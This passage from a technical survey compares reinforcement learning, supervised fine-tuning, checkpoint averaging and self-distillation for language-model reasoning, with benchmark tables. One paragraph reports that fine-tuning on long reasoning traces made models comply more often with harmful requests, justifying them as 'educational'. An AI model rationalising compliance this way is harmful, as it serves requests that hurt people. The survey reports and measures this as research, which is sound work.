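| Model and measure | GRPO | GRPO with entropy term | Pass@k training | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, k = 1 | 41.8% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, k = 64 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, k = 1 | 47.4% | 48.0% | 42.7% | 47.6% |
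| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, k = 64 | 79.7% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, k = 1 | 34.1% | 31.4% | 28.8% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, k = 64 | 68.4% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 73.2% |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Pass@1 hardly changed on the two larger models but fell by two points on the smallest. The experiments included no baseline trained only on successes.

UCPO's correct solutions also differed more from one another than GRPO's. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of mathematical expressions in each correct solution that didn't occur in the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.215 with UCPO and 0.182 with GRPO. This measure is better evidence of different reasoning than a count of different words, although writing the same step in another notation would also raise the score. UCPO's weights depend on the probability of each individual trace,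 so an unusual phrasing of a common method can get the same boost as a rare method.

Giving every correct trace equal probability is also a questionable ideal, since a language model can write countless correct traces, many of them rambling. Training can instead preserve the original model's preferences. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) does this for diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The training target multiplies the original model's probabilities by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β a constant, and rescales the results. A then stays five times as likely as B, and as β grows, the target approaches that of exact filtering. The paper compares this method with two other reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models. On mathematics and programming benchmarks, the new method improved on the untrained model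 at every number of attempts from 1 to 16, and a language model acting as judge found a wider range of correct solution strategies in its outputs.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, change the reward instead. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean and found that GRPO mostly raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely. It almost never did so for the least likely ones, and with many attempts the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Their unlikeliness reward ranks the G attempts at a theorem from most probable (rank 0) to least probable, and gives each correct attempt

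1 − β(G − rank)/G

They used β = 0.25 and 32 attempts, so the reward for a correct attempt ranges from 0.75 if it is the most probable of the 32 to 0.99 if it is the least probable. Wrong attempts still get no reward. If the rewards in the earlier example were 0.75 for A and 1 for B, A's lead would still grow, but about half as fast as with equal rewards.

During one pass through 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model proved 7,707. The model proved 7,860 while training with GRPO and 8,023 while training with the unlikeliness reward. On held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved the success rate over many attempts but slightly lowered it at one and two attempts. These runs also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but in a separate test, this penalty alone only prevented deterioration.

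With two updates from each batch, the model proved 8,008 theorems, almost as many as with the new reward. He and colleagues attribute this to the first update pushing the likely proofs past GRPO's clipping limit, so that the second acts mainly on the rarer ones. Combining both changes gave the best result, 8,065 theorems. The number of unique proofs fell at first in the combined run and then recovered, whereas it kept falling in the other runs. A unique proof may still use a familiar argument, so the count is a poor measure of how many different ideas the model used. He and colleagues write in their introduction that their approach substantially outperforms expert iteration, but they give no figures to compare the two.

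### Bonuses for rarely seen answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, encourage exploration by rewarding rare final answers, which are easier to count than methods. Their untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many attempts. If training has produced an answer N times for a question, an attempt with that answer gets a bonus proportional to 1/√N. They leave the final answer's tokens out of the update so that the model can't earn the bonus by attaching an odd answer to its usual trace.

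This bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it sent the models back to wrong answers too often. They got better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for the first three occurrences of an answer, zero at the fourth and negative after that. A second method penalises an attempt according to how many others in the same batch give the same answer, without counting earlier occurrences.

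Both methods beat GRPO on nearly all measures from pass@1 to pass@32, with one Llama and one Qwen model. The history-based bonus generally gave the best peak results, while the batch penalty preserved more variety at the end of training. Song and colleagues didn't compare either method with filtered behaviour cloning.

The batch penalty mostly increased the variety of wrong answers. In batches of eight attempts at unsolved questions, the Qwen model gave 4.8 different answers with GRPO and 5.4 with the batch penalty. On solved questions, it gave 2.3 with both. Methods A and B lead to the same answer, so a bonus based on answers can't preserve B. The bonus can still help the model solve a problem for the first time.

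The same study supports the idea that narrowing spreads from one problem to another. During ordinary GRPO training, the models gave fewer distinct answers than the untrained models, even to questions they hadn't yet solved. GRPO makes no direct update on such questions, so the change must have come from training on other questions.

### Entropy control

An entropy bonus also moves probability to wrong answers, as it did for the policy with 20 outputs. Suppose the 40% of wrong answers in the example consists of four answers with a probability of 0.1 each. The bonus then raises the probability of each by the same amount as that of B.

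In Lochab and colleagues' experiments, adding entropy to the objective raised both pass@1 and pass@64 on one of three models. On the other two, it lowered pass@1 and raised pass@64 by less than a point. The correct solutions became more alike, with the share of unique expressions falling from 0.182 to 0.154. Entropy can therefore rise without any gain in the number of correct methods. In Tajwar and colleagues' tests, an entropy bonus beat GRPO at every k but scored far below MaxRL. The higher clipping limit that helped RAFT++ is more selective than an entropy bonus because it affects only successful attempts.

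### Averaging early and late checkpoints

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, leave the training unchanged and average the weights of two checkpoints from the same run:

w = ½ w(early) + ½ w(late)

Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were fine-tuned for ten passes through 30,000 examples from MetaMath, a dataset of rephrased problems with synthetic solutions. During training, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k peaked early and then fell. The late model tended to repeat one sequence of arithmetic operations for each GSM8K problem, so it had lost variety in its solutions as well as in their wording. Combining an early checkpoint with a late one produces a single model, which takes no more compute to run than either checkpoint.

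Averaging the weights of the late checkpoint and the one from the end of the first pass gave a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH-500, majority voting and selection by a reward model also worked 5 to 7% better with the averaged model than with the late checkpoint. The method adapts WiSE-FT, which other researchers developed to make fine-tuned models more robust to unfamiliar data.

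Dang and colleagues analyse the trade-off through the error rate on each problem. For two attempts, the relation is exact:

1 − pass@2 = (mean error rate)² + variance of the error rate across problems

In the earlier two-problem example, training changed the success rates from 30% each to 90% and 0%. The mean error rate fell from 0.7 to 0.55, but the variance rose from 0 to about 0.20, so pass@2 fell from 51% to 49.5%. Long fine-tuning has this effect on real test sets. Sampling more randomly reduces the variance but raises the mean error, while averaging checkpoints reduced both.

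MetaMath's solutions come from another model and passed a final-answer check, so the baseline is close to one round of filtered behaviour cloning. None of the GRPO variants above was compared with such a baseline. The experiment doesn't show whether averaging would keep helping over repeated rounds of self-training, when each round's data come from the averaged model.

GRPO training that started from the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than training from either the early or the late checkpoint. Dang and colleagues also analyse a simple setting with several equally good actions and one bad one. They prove that REINFORCE with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy keeps the good actions in their original proportions, so it never makes them more even. In that setting, reinforcement learning does not restore a solution method lost during supervised fine-tuning.

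## Loss of ability outside the training tasks

Training a model on one kind of problem changes parameters that it also uses for other tasks. A model fine-tuned on mathematics may get worse at programming, or stop following instructions it used to follow. Researchers often blame supervised fine-tuning for such losses and recommend reinforcement learning instead. Filtered behaviour cloning uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning but, like reinforcement learning, trains on the model's own attempts.

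### Overfitting, failed transfer and forgetting

"Poor generalisation" can refer to three different results. Suppose a model scores 40% on mathematics, 30% on chemistry and 50% on programming, and then trains on a set of mathematics problems until it solves 90% of them. If it still scores 40% on new mathematics problems, it has overfitted. If it reaches 60% on those but stays at 30% in chemistry, its new skill hasn't transferred to chemistry. If its programming score drops to 35%, it has forgotten something it could do before. One training run can produce both transfer and forgetting, and the starting model's scores are needed to distinguish a failure to transfer from forgetting.

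How much a model changes in training also depends on who wrote the examples. A model that usually solves the pens problem in two lines barely changes when it imitates one of its own two-line solutions. Imitating a teacher model that writes 500 words and checks the result twice takes a much larger change, even though the answer is still 15. Most of the evidence against SFT comes from experiments with solutions written by a teacher model or an expert.

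### The claim that SFT memorises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case against SFT in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on a card game where it had to combine the values of four cards to make 24, and on a navigation task where it followed written directions through real streets. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and the model gave its turns as compass directions. In one set of tests, the same cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the model gave its turns as "left" or "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests kept the rules but changed the cards from black suits to red ones, or the streets from New York to cities around the world.

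A first stage of SFT taught the model the answer format. From that checkpoint, Chu and colleagues continued with either more SFT or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Change between training and test | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
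| Directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour, images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City, images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The scores for changed directions measure the share of single steps that were correct, and the other scores measure the share of tasks completed. On the city test, which has only 18 routes, SFT completed one fewer route after training and reinforcement learning completed eleven more.

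All six tests are variations on the training tasks, so they don't measure transfer to another domain. They show that SFT made the model worse at versions of the task it could partly handle before, a loss that involves both overfitting and forgetting. This is probably because the rule never changed during training, so a model that ignored the stated rule and always counted a king as 10 could still get every training example right.

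The two methods also differed in more than their loss functions. SFT used single, perfect expert answers, whereas the model trained with reinforcement learning could try a problem several times and received a message about its mistake after each try. In the text-only card game, reinforcement learning improved the score under the changed rule by 6.0 points with ten tries per problem, but by only 0.5 points with one. Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on imperfect attempts containing errors and feedback messages, and performance under the changed rule still declined. They concluded that SFT itself, not its data, causes memorisation. But they never fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the SFT loss from that of examples written by someone else.

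### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made that separation and measured forgetting directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval and MMLU. Because a model that learns more may also forget more, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO left the old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT weakened them as it improved performance on the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

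Their explanation is that a model forgets more the further its answers on the new task move from those of the starting model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y)/π(y)]

averaged over the new task's prompts, where π₀ is the starting model and π the fine-tuned one. The measure needs no data from the old tasks, so developers can monitor it during training.

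To test this, the researchers used a small network that had learned to recognise items of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For an image of a 2, any even digit counted as a correct answer. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, while SFT used labels from one arbitrary choice among the correct digits. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

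Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary SFT by training on the model's own attempts and by penalising failures. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these features on the chemistry task and found that using the model's own attempts protected against forgetting, whereas Lai and colleagues (2025) had credited the penalties. Training only on the model's own fresh successes preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. SimPO, a relative of DPO that here used another model's wrong answers as rejected examples, caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

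This is the most direct evidence about filtered behaviour cloning, and it suggests that the filter doesn't cause the forgetting. But it covers only one task and one small model, and all the successful attempts came from the current policy. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test how much attempts from older policies, as used in STaR and related methods, weaken the protection against forgetting.

They also prove that, of all the policies that always answer correctly, exact filtering produces the one with the smallest divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) from the starting model. Take the earlier problem that a model solves by method A with probability 0.5 and by method B with probability 0.1. These three policies are all 100% accurate:

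| Policy after training | A | B | KL(π ‖ π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filtering | 83% | 17% | 0.51 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always B, copied from a teacher | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the digit network by SFT on the correct labels closest to its original answers, which caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Their proof implies that these labels have the same distribution as the network's answers would have after exact filtering, so the best result in the experiment came from an idealised form of filtered behaviour cloning.

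Policy-gradient training also ends at the closest fully accurate policy, according to a further theorem that treats this training as alternating between exact filtering and refitting the model. In the earlier calculation, however, many small gradient steps increased A's lead over B from 5 to 33, so ordinary policy gradients can end further away than exact filtering would. Filtered training also drifts when small samples happen to leave out B. The theorem also uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although the two predicted it almost equally well in the digit experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why a large shift on one task damages others.

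### Transfer that appears only after longer training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many experiments stop training before the gains from SFT appear on other tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct traces from the larger Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in programming and science, and it followed instructions less well than before training. This matches the usual criticism of SFT. Over eight passes, however, most scores outside mathematics dipped, recovered and finished above the starting level.

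The model's answers were longest around the time its scores were lowest, and it kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate, and it abandoned fewer lines of thought. Ren and colleagues infer that a model copies the length of a teacher's reasoning before it learns to reason effectively. In the smallest model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, answers stayed long and performance improved little or declined, even in mathematics.

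They then varied the data. The benchmarks below cover mathematics (AIME 2024), programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA Diamond) and following precise instructions (IFEval):

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Teacher's long traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Teacher's final explanations only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
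| Human solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Teacher's long traces for Countdown | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The first three datasets after the untrained baseline contain the same mathematics problems. Training on the human solutions caused clear forgetting and lowered the programming score by 17 points. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the solutions, many of which are short and skip steps. The solutions may also have been unlike anything the model would write, in which case the distance explanation predicts the same result. Training on long traces for Countdown improved programming and science, even though Countdown involves only arithmetic. The model must have learned something more general than the content of the problems, such as trying an idea, checking it and going back.

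These gains came with a loss of safety. On 300 harmful requests, models trained on the long traces complied much more often than before, while training on the final explanations alone increased compliance far less. The models often justified answering, for instance by concluding that the request was for educational purposes. A detector based on set phrases found such justifications in 67.3% of responses after training on long traces, 31.0% after training on the explanations and 6.3% before training. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because long responses have more room for such phrases. Even so, the rise in compliance shows that the same training run can extend a model's reasoning to new subjects and weaken its refusal of harmful requests.

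Ren and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, though it had the help of a stronger teacher. Their work disproves the claim that the SFT loss prevents transfer. It is less informative about filtered behaviour cloning, because their SFT runs used only solutions written by other models or people. The early dip might be smaller or absent when a model imitates its own attempts, since it doesn't have to learn an unfamiliar way of writing.

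### Where the attempts come from, and how many there are

Comparisons of reinforcement learning with SFT usually give reinforcement learning much more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. They then fine-tuned the original model on attempts at the same problems, generated either by Qwen3-14B, a stronger teacher model, or by the GRPO-trained model. They measured transfer as the average score on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics. The original model scored 33.8 and the GRPO model 43.8.

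| Training data for SFT | Teacher's attempts | GRPO model's attempts | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct attempt per problem | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| As many attempts as GRPO used, correct and incorrect | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

With one correct attempt per problem, SFT matched GRPO in mathematics but transferred less well to other tasks. SFT transferred almost as well as GRPO when it trained on the same number of correct attempts that GRPO had seen (39,623), and adding 98,641 incorrect attempts removed the remaining difference. The best large mixture took 90% of its data from the GRPO model and 10% from the teacher. Its lead over GRPO is too small to be meaningful, since each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. Results on Qwen3-8B-Base were similar, where the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO scored 42.5.

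Using more data helped much less when the data came from the teacher. SFT on all the teacher's attempts was still seven points behind GRPO. The successful version needed attempts from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, so SFT passed on the result of that training rather than replacing it. Hou and colleagues didn't test SFT on attempts from the original model, where filtered behaviour cloning would start.

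A control experiment tested whether the incorrect attempts helped because they were incorrect. Replacing about 10,000 of them with new correct ones gave a score of 43.4, compared with 43.7 before. This suggests that the number of different attempts matters more than whether their answers are right, but the control changed only a tenth of the incorrect attempts. The incorrect attempts may also have been nearly as good as correct ones. In a large sample of them, one language model judged the reasoning before the final answer to be entirely or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and another in 82%.

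Hou and colleagues also checked that the gain didn't come from longer training. Three passes through the correct attempts took almost as much computation as one pass through the full set, but transfer was worse. Ren and colleagues found that, with the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000 (59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA Diamond), which seems to conflict with this result. But each problem already appears eight times in Hou and colleagues' full dataset, with a different attempt each time. Both results are consistent with the view that a model benefits from returning to the same problems, and more so if it sees a new solution each time.

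Some of the apparent failure to transfer may be a failure to answer in the expected form. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%, the model trained on one teacher attempt per problem scored 1.1%. Ignorance alone can't explain a score so far below chance. The model probably gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read, or ran out of space before answering. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for most of GRPO's average lead over SFT with one attempt per problem. Without them, the lead shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0 when SFT uses the teacher's data, and from 5.1 to 1.6 when it uses the GRPO model's data.

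### Rare solution methods

To explain why more attempts help, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction. The model identified 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often on questions outside mathematics.

Part of this increase in coverage is automatic, because Hou and colleagues counted a method as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times. A better test left out solutions with rare methods but kept the dataset about the same size. On MMLU-Pro, the resulting model used rare methods in 40 correct answers, compared with 108 for the model trained on the unrestricted data, so rare methods in the training data do affect what the model does later. But if the test used all of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000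 questions, 68 more correct answers would raise the score by only about half a point. Rare methods therefore seem to explain little of the overall gain.

A theorem in the same paper formalizes the argument for a very simple transformer. Each training question has several correct answers, each tied to a different clue, and a test question contains only one of the clues. A model trained by SFT does well if the clue's answer was common enough in the training data, but succeeds at most half the time if it was rare. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns all the correct answers equally and succeeds on every clue. This balance depends on exact gradients and equal starting probabilities. Lochab and colleagues' 20-output policy also started with equal probabilities, but GRPO with sampled attempts made it settle on a single correct output in every run.

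The choice of problems may matter as well. Hou and colleagues found that SFT on one correct attempt for each of the 10,000 problems solved during GRPO training transferred better than SFT on a larger set that also included harder problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, attributes part of reinforcement learning's advantage to an implicit preference for problems of medium difficulty, and filters SFT data to reduce the gap. Filtered behaviour cloning only partly favours medium difficulty, because it drops problems that the model never solves but keeps those it always solves.

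### Restarts and KL penalties

If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, the simplest remedy is to return to that model before each round, as STaR does. Singh and colleagues' restarted model did better on HumanEval than one trained continuously, which fits this explanation, although better transfer could also have produced the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues provide indirect support. They used SFT to copy a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the copy learned and forgot about as much as the original, so training on an improved model's outputs needn't cause extra forgetting. Restarts aren't essential, however, because the GRPO runs never returned to the starting model and still caused little forgetting.

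Developers can also penalise distance directly. With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximises

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β) and rescales the result. If the starting model succeeds 60% of the time, β = 0.5 gives a success rate of about 92%. With β = 0.1, the success rate is practically 100%. The penalty thus discourages changes that don't raise the reward, but a strong one also limits learning.

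Shenfeld and colleagues note that KL penalties, which developers originally added to keep training stable, also reduce forgetting, which supports the distance explanation. Neither their reinforcement learning runs nor those of Hou and colleagues used a KL penalty, so penalties can't explain the advantage of reinforcement learning in those experiments. A penalty would make the most difference when training on a teacher's solutions or on stale attempts, where nothing else keeps the model close to its starting point.

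### Reweighting the examples

Another approach keeps the examples but reduces the influence of those that would change the model most. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from Wu, Zhou and colleagues' *On the Generalization of SFT* (2026), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability p and treats that weight as a constant. Ordinary SFT raises the score of the demonstrated token in proportion to 1 − p, and DFT raises it in proportion to p(1 − p):

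| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT changes the model most on tokens that it would almost never write, whereas DFT gives those tokens almost no weight. DFT is therefore based on the assumption that imitation harms the model by forcing it towards unfamiliar text, which is close to the distance explanation. Ren and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues tested DFT on solutions of uneven quality. Some of its advantage over SFT may come from down-weighting bad examples, and SFT on better data might achieve the same.

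On a model's own successes, DFT has less to correct, because the model usually gave those tokens a reasonable probability when it wrote them. It could also speed up premature convergence. Suppose a single token decides between methods A and B, and the filtered data contain them in a ratio of five to one. SFT is at its optimum when the model reproduces that ratio. The DFT gradient is the gradient of

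(5/6) π(A) + (1/6) π(B)

which is largest when the model always chooses A. A developer who used DFT to limit forgetting would therefore have to watch for a loss of variety.

Other schemes weight examples for different reasons. GLOW gives extra weight to examples that the model is slow to learn, so its weighting is often the opposite of DFT's. Its results support the view that SFT transfers badly when the model has learned all it can from a few easy patterns. iw-SFT uses weights to correct for changes in the policy since the data were collected. It is designed to raise the success rate, not to preserve other abilities.

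### Broader and better-chosen data

Broader data can remove the shortcuts that cause overfitting. If some of Chu and colleagues' training examples had counted a king as 10 and others as 13, the model would have had to read the rule. Developers using filtered behaviour cloning can similarly vary the instructions and the kinds of problem for which the model samples solutions. This fits the view that what a model learns depends more on the data than on the loss function.

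A teacher can contribute methods that the model never samples, which is a different kind of variety from collecting more attempts at the same problems, as Hou and colleagues did. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) grouped similar solutions among 256 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced an average of 4.4 distinct correct solutions, compared with 3.3 for a version trained with reinforcement learning and 22.2 for one fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The fine-tuned model also solved problems more often, which by itself leaves more correct solutions to count. Adding a small share of a teacher's solutions to a dataset of mostly familiar text, as in Hou and colleagues' best mixture, is one way to gain new methods without changing the model much.

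Correctness is a poor guide to which teacher's solutions to add. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned four models on correct traces for the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. Models trained on traces from gpt-oss-120b scored 5 to 21 points higher on average on new mathematics problems than those trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The models fitted the DeepSeek traces more closely, and longer training didn't close the gap, so neither a poor fit nor too little training explains it. The DeepSeek traces switched more often to a new idea without following up the last one, and the models learned to do the same. Removing the traces that switched most often raised the average score by up to 3.6 points, even though it left less training data.

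Data-centred and distance-centred remedies can conflict, because learning new methods requires a model to write text to which it previously assigned low probability. On-policy distillation is meant to reconcile them by having a teacher model grade the tokens of the student's own attempts.

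## Token-by-token feedback on the model's own attempts

Filtering and GRPO score an attempt by its final answer and give every token in it the same weight. The checker supplies one bit of information even for an attempt of several thousand tokens, so the update can't distinguish the wrong step from the sound ones. Setlur and colleagues located bad steps by sampling continuations from points along an attempt, which takes a lot of computation. On-policy distillation gets a score for every token by running a second model over the attempt once.

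### A stronger model as teacher

The model in training, called the student, writes an attempt y at problem x. A teacher model then reads the attempt and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position, without writing anything. A common choice of loss is

Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ T(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

where π is the student and T the teacher. Up to a constant, this loss gives each possible token v an advantage of log [T(v)/π(v)], which is positive if the teacher rates the token as more likely than the student does.

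The table uses attempt 2 at the pens problem, which multiplies correctly and then subtracts wrongly, and treats each step as one token. The student's probabilities are the same as earlier, and the teacher's are made up for illustration. The last column assumes that two of eight attempts were correct.

| Step | Student | Teacher | Distillation advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.29 | −0.58 |
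| 24 − 9 = | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 0.01 | −3.51 | −0.58 |

A filter would discard this attempt, and GRPO would penalise the multiplication as much as the mistake. Distillation slightly rewards the multiplication and penalises only the wrong result. It also raises the probability of 15 at the last position, with an advantage of +0.40, although the student didn't write 15 in this attempt. Distillation can do this without a successful attempt or a checker.

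*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) set out the general method. In one of its tests, the student was FLAN-T5 Large, which scored 14.4% on GSM8K, and the teacher was a copy fine-tuned on GSM8K, which scored 20.5%. The distilled students outscored their teacher, and training on the student's own attempts worked better than training on fixed data. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* replicated the Qwen3 developers' finding that the method can match reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe the method as increasingly common and cite the reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. The method's main drawback is that it needs a better model to learn from, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

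### The same model as teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt includes extra information, such as a correct solution or an error message. Unlike in STaR's rationalisation, the student generates the trace without this information, and the teacher only scores it.

An ideal self-teacher would give the student's own probabilities, conditional on the attempt succeeding. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, show by Bayes' rule that these would be

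T(v) = π(v) × (success rate after v) / (success rate before v)

In the pens problem, the model multiplies first with probability 0.6 and then succeeds two times in three, compared with one in two overall. The ideal teacher therefore gives multiplication a probability of 0.6 × (2/3)/(1/2) = 0.8, the figure in the table. It gives 0.2 to adding 6 and 9, and 0 to adding 4 and 6. Exact filtering has the same target probabilities. A perfect self-teacher would therefore produce the same policy as filtered behaviour cloning, but the model would also learn from failed attempts. A real self-teacher has only a particular solution or message in its prompt, and its probabilities may reflect features of that text unrelated to success.

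Two papers published in January 2026 introduced versions of this idea. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which shows the teacher a stored reference solution. This provides a training signal on every problem but requires a written solution for each one. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). For a failed attempt, SDPO shows the teacher a successful attempt from the same group, the output of the failed program, or both.

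In one example from the SDPO paper, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model's predictions differed from its earlier answer at only a few tokens, around the upper limit of the range. The model located the error without seeing a corrected program. SDPO can therefore learn from a group of attempts with no successes if the environment returns error messages. If the checker returns only right or wrong, such a group gives the teacher no new information, and SDPO has no advantage over GRPO.

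### Early results and cost

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO on multiple-choice science questions, a test of choosing and calling software tools, and LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems:

| Model and task | Untrained | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, four sciences and tool use | 49.5% | 70.4% | 72.0% |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct, four sciences and tool use | 30.5% | 63.2% | 68.0% |
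| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 27.9% | 41.2% | 48.8% |

The first two rows show averages of the best scores reached within five hours of training. The gap in Olmo's chemistry score, 80.0% with SDPO against 56.7% with GRPO, accounts for about 70% of SDPO's total lead in those rows. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average.

The programming experiment included a form of filtered behaviour cloning, in which the informed copy of the model wrote new programs and the student learned to imitate the successful ones. This scored 42.7%, slightly above GRPO but six points below SDPO, and it needed twice as many generated attempts as SDPO for the same number of steps. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that all its tokens had the same weight, SDPO still beat GRPO but did worse than with a separate weight for each token. Both the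 richer feedback and the token scores therefore contributed. SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

SDPO was also used to train Qwen3-8B on single problems that the model almost never solved. On nine very hard programming problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling. It solved one of them after 321 attempts. Repeated sampling never solved that problem, so filtering and GRPO would have had no correct attempt to start learning from.

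OPSD's clearest gain was on Qwen3-1.7B. It raised the average of the model's best scores on three mathematics competitions from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO raised it to 37.7%. With Qwen3-8B, OPSD reached 64.8% and GRPO 64.0%.

OPSD generated one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. The difference in tokens overstates the saving in computation, because OPSD's teacher also has to process the attempt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematical reasoning, cites a comparison with equalised budgets in which an OPSD step on Qwen3-8B took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2. The overhead is proportionally smaller for long attempts, because a model can score all the tokens in parallel but must generate them one at a time. Comparing probabilities over a vocabulary of about 150,000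 tokens also takes memory, so SDPO compares only the student's most likely tokens, typically 100, and groups the rest together.

### Testing on new problems

SDPO's programming result has a serious weakness. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems, using half of each problem's test cases, and then evaluated the model on the same problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half of the problems held out. After 200 steps, accuracy had changed by the following number of percentage points:

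| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
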